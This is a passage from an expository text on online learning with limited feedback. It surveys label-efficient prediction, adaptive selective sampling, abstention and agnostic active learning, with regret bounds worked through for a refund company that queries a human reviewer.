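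Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction*, study a method that makes this correction and never deletes anyone. In their setting, the system answers each question first and then decides whether to request the true answer. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's textbook *Prediction Learning and Games* (2006) gives the procedure for about m requests in T questions:

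1. Give every predictor a weight of 1.
2. For each question, pick a predictor at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and give its answer.
3. Request the true answer with probability m/T, whether or not the predictors agree.
4. After a request, multiply the weight of every predictor that was wrong by exp(−√(2 ln N/m)).

For ten predictors and 500 requests, the factor in the last step is about 0.91, so each observed error reduces a predictor's weight by about 9%. A good predictor can recover from a few early errors because the others lose weight too.

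The expected number of errors exceeds that of the best predictor by at most

T√(2 ln N/m).

This excess is called the regret. With ten predictors, 10,000 questions and 500 requests, the regret is at most 960 on average, so if the best predictor makes 100 errors, the system makes at most 1,060 on average. This limit is lower than 1,900, but still more than ten times the best predictor's 100 errors.

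The method is more attractive in long runs, because the excess as a share of all questions depends only on N and m, not on the length of the run. With ten predictors, about 46,000 requests keep the expected error rate within one percentage point of the best predictor's, whether the run has a million questions or a billion. In a run of a million questions, however, one percentage point is 10,000 errors. A pool of a million predictors needs only six times as many requests to stay within the same margin.

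This limit applies to the average over the system's random choices. The textbook also gives a limit that holds with a chosen probability. For ten predictors and a probability of 95%, that second limit is nearly nine times as high.

No method can do much better if it answers before it requests the truth. The textbook proves this for a pool with one predictor that always answers yes and one that always answers no. Each true answer is a coin flip with a bias of 1/(4√m) in an unknown direction. After m requests, the system still has at least a 28% chance of choosing the less likely answer, and each time it does, its chance of an error rises by twice the bias. The excess is therefore at least 0.14T/√m, which shrinks with m at the same rate as the upper limit.

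In this setting, a request always comes too late to prevent an error. The refund system outputs the reviewer's answer when it queries, so each query can prevent an error as well as provide information. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) covers this case. If the system makes up to k queries at random moments and gets feedback only then, the excess is at most the smaller of

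2T√(2 ln N/k) and 2T² ln N/k²,

as long as k is at least about √(T ln T/2). If the system queries a fixed share q of the questions, the second expression is 2 ln N/q², which doesn't grow with the length of the run. For ten predictors and q = 5%, the expected excess is at most about 1,840 errors, even over a billion questions.

This is possible because the queries also prevent some errors that the best predictor would have made. If the best predictor is often wrong, each query improves the system's error count relative to that predictor's, and if it is rarely wrong, its record soon distinguishes it from the others.

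All these methods accept errors that the enumeration algorithm would avoid. Suppose one of ten predictors is always correct and the other nine are wrong on the first question. The enumeration algorithm queries the overseer, while label-efficient prediction picks a predictor at random and has a 90% chance of answering wrongly. Li and colleagues point out that a KWIK system can't use such methods unmodified, because it has to avoid mistakes throughout the run. They leave open whether anyone could adapt the closely related selective sampling methods, which adjust the probability of a request as they go.

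### Asking more often when the predictors disagree

Random requests at a constant rate are wasteful when some questions are plainly more informative than others. Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023), in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, let the rate depend on how the weights divide. If predictors with a share A of the total weight say yes, the system says yes with probability A. It then requests the true answer with a probability of about

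4A(1 − A).

An even split gives 100%, a split of 90 to 10 gives 36%, and a split of 99 to 1 gives 4%. To keep the guarantee exact, Castro and colleagues add a small amount, at most 1.4 percentage points for ten predictors and 10,000 questions.

The expected excess is then at most √(T ln N/2), or 107 errors in this example, the same limit quoted for a system that sees every true answer. The number of requests depends on how much more accurate the best predictor is than the others. If its expected error rate is always lower than theirs by at least Δ, the system needs roughly √T/Δ² requests, ignoring constants and logarithms. With a million questions and a gap of ten percentage points, that is about 100,000. If no predictor is clearly better than the rest, the system may have to request a constant share of all the answers.

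A regret guarantee doesn't require any requests to the overseer when all the predictors agree. If a unanimous answer is wrong, the best predictor is wrong too, so the error doesn't add to the regret. A system can therefore meet the guarantee while every predictor makes the same mistake, which is the failure that audits are meant to find. Weighting does help with a different failure, deleting a predictor that was right, because a predictor with a low weight can still cause a request.

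Castro and colleagues also consider a pool of N predictors, one of which is always correct. The system gives the majority's answer and deletes any predictor it has seen make an error. When the predictors disagree and the minority is a share s of those remaining, the system requests the truth with probability 1/log₂(1/s). The expected number of errors is at most log₂ N, the same limit as for the Halving algorithm under full feedback.

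With 1,024 singletons, for example, one predictor disagrees with the other 1,023 about each account, so at first the system requests the truth 10% of the time. If the dissenter is right and its account keeps coming up, the system makes an average of ten errors, equal to log₂ 1,024, before it finds out that the dissenter is right. This is a workable alternative to querying on every disputed question for a company that can tolerate about ten errors but sees the reviewer's answers only on request.

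### Paying a price to abstain

Another approach assigns a loss to each abstention and bounds the total loss. *Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017) gives each expert a predictor and a rule for when to abstain. An error adds a loss of 1 and an abstention adds a loss of c. With K experts and T questions, the learner's expected total loss exceeds the best expert's by at most √(2(c² + 1)T ln K). For ten experts, 10,000 questions and c = 1/25, this bound is equivalent to about 215 errors.

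In the setting Cortes and colleagues study, the system receives the true answer only when it predicts, which is the reverse of the refund company's feedback. This would suit a company that passes difficult requests to another department and never hears what happened to them. Cortes and colleagues mention voice assistants as an application, where abstaining means asking the user to rephrase. A system with query-only feedback can't use their algorithm as it stands, because it wouldn't receive the answers the algorithm learns from.

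When the system sees the truth every time, the option to abstain can be worth much more. *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention* (2020) gives a limit on the excess cost of order

(ln N)/(1 − 2c),

compared with √(T ln N) for a system that must always answer. With ten predictors, 10,000 questions and c = 1/25, these expressions are about 2.5 and 152, before constants. The saving comes from questions on which the weights divide evenly. Guessing there costs 1/2 on average and abstaining costs only c, and the difference pays for the errors that the system makes while it learns which predictors are good. If c is close to 1/2, there is almost nothing to gain, and the limit becomes very large.

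The guarantee again compares the system with the best predictor. If that predictor makes 100 errors, the guarantee allows the system a total cost slightly above 100, and much of that can come from errors.

### Active learning without a perfect predictor

Researchers in active learning faced the same problem with CAL, which permanently discards a predictor after one wrong answer. *Agnostic* active learning doesn't assume that any predictor is perfect. It aims to find a predictor whose error rate is at most ε above the lowest in the class, using fewer labels than *passive* learning, where the program gets labels for randomly chosen examples.

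*Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* (2025) summarizes the early results. In 2006, researchers proposed the first agnostic algorithm with a useful limit on labels, but later work showed that in the fully agnostic case active learning can't, in general, do much better than passive learning. This is because choosing examples carefully doesn't remove noise. The program may need a number of labels that grows like 1/ε² to distinguish two predictors whose error rates differ by ε, so halving ε takes four times as many.

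Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning*, shows that active learning still saves labels for every class of predictors. The main term in the number of labels is the passive-learning term multiplied by a factor proportional to the best predictor's error rate, so the saving is largest when the best predictor is nearly perfect. Hanneke's algorithm also removes an additional factor that earlier general results had in this term, such as the disagreement coefficient, which is 512 for a pool of 1,024 singletons and could cancel the whole saving.

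This would help a company choose a predictor before using it to handle refunds, but the company still wouldn't know which of the predictor's later answers were wrong. If the best predictor is wrong on 1% of requests, a predictor within one percentage point of it could be wrong on 2%, which is 2,000 errors a day on 100,000 requests.

Rare answers still take many queries to find, even for a program that can design its own questions. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) studies rules that draw a straight boundary between yes and no, for points from a bell-shaped distribution in d dimensions. It gives an efficient method whose error rate is at most a constant multiple of the best rule's, plus ε. If the rarer answer applies to a share p of the points, the method needs roughly the smaller of 1/p and 1/ε queries, plus d times a power of log(1/ε). The paper argues that no method can avoid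 the first term. If one point in 1,000 has the rarer answer and ε is smaller than that, this term alone is on the order of 1,000 queries. Audits have the same limitation, since a fault that affects one unanimous answer in 1,000 takes about 1,000 audits to find on average.

Allowing the final predictor to abstain can reduce the number of labels much further. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) describes an efficient algorithm that needs a number of labels growing only as a power of log(1/ε), without assuming low noise. When ε falls from 1% to 0.01%, 1/ε² grows by a factor of 10,000, while log(1/ε) only doubles. In the guarantee, each abstention counts as slightly less than half an error, so it is scored a little better than a random guess.

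The algorithm abstains only where the two possible answers are almost equally likely. Abstaining there also keeps it from using labels on questions that look informative only because the answers are noisy. For the refund company, these would be requests on which careful reviewers are evenly divided. More labels wouldn't settle them, and the company could send them to the reviewer without using the replies to judge the predictors. The predictor can still be wrong on the requests it answers, because even the best possible rule makes errors when reviewers sometimes disagree.
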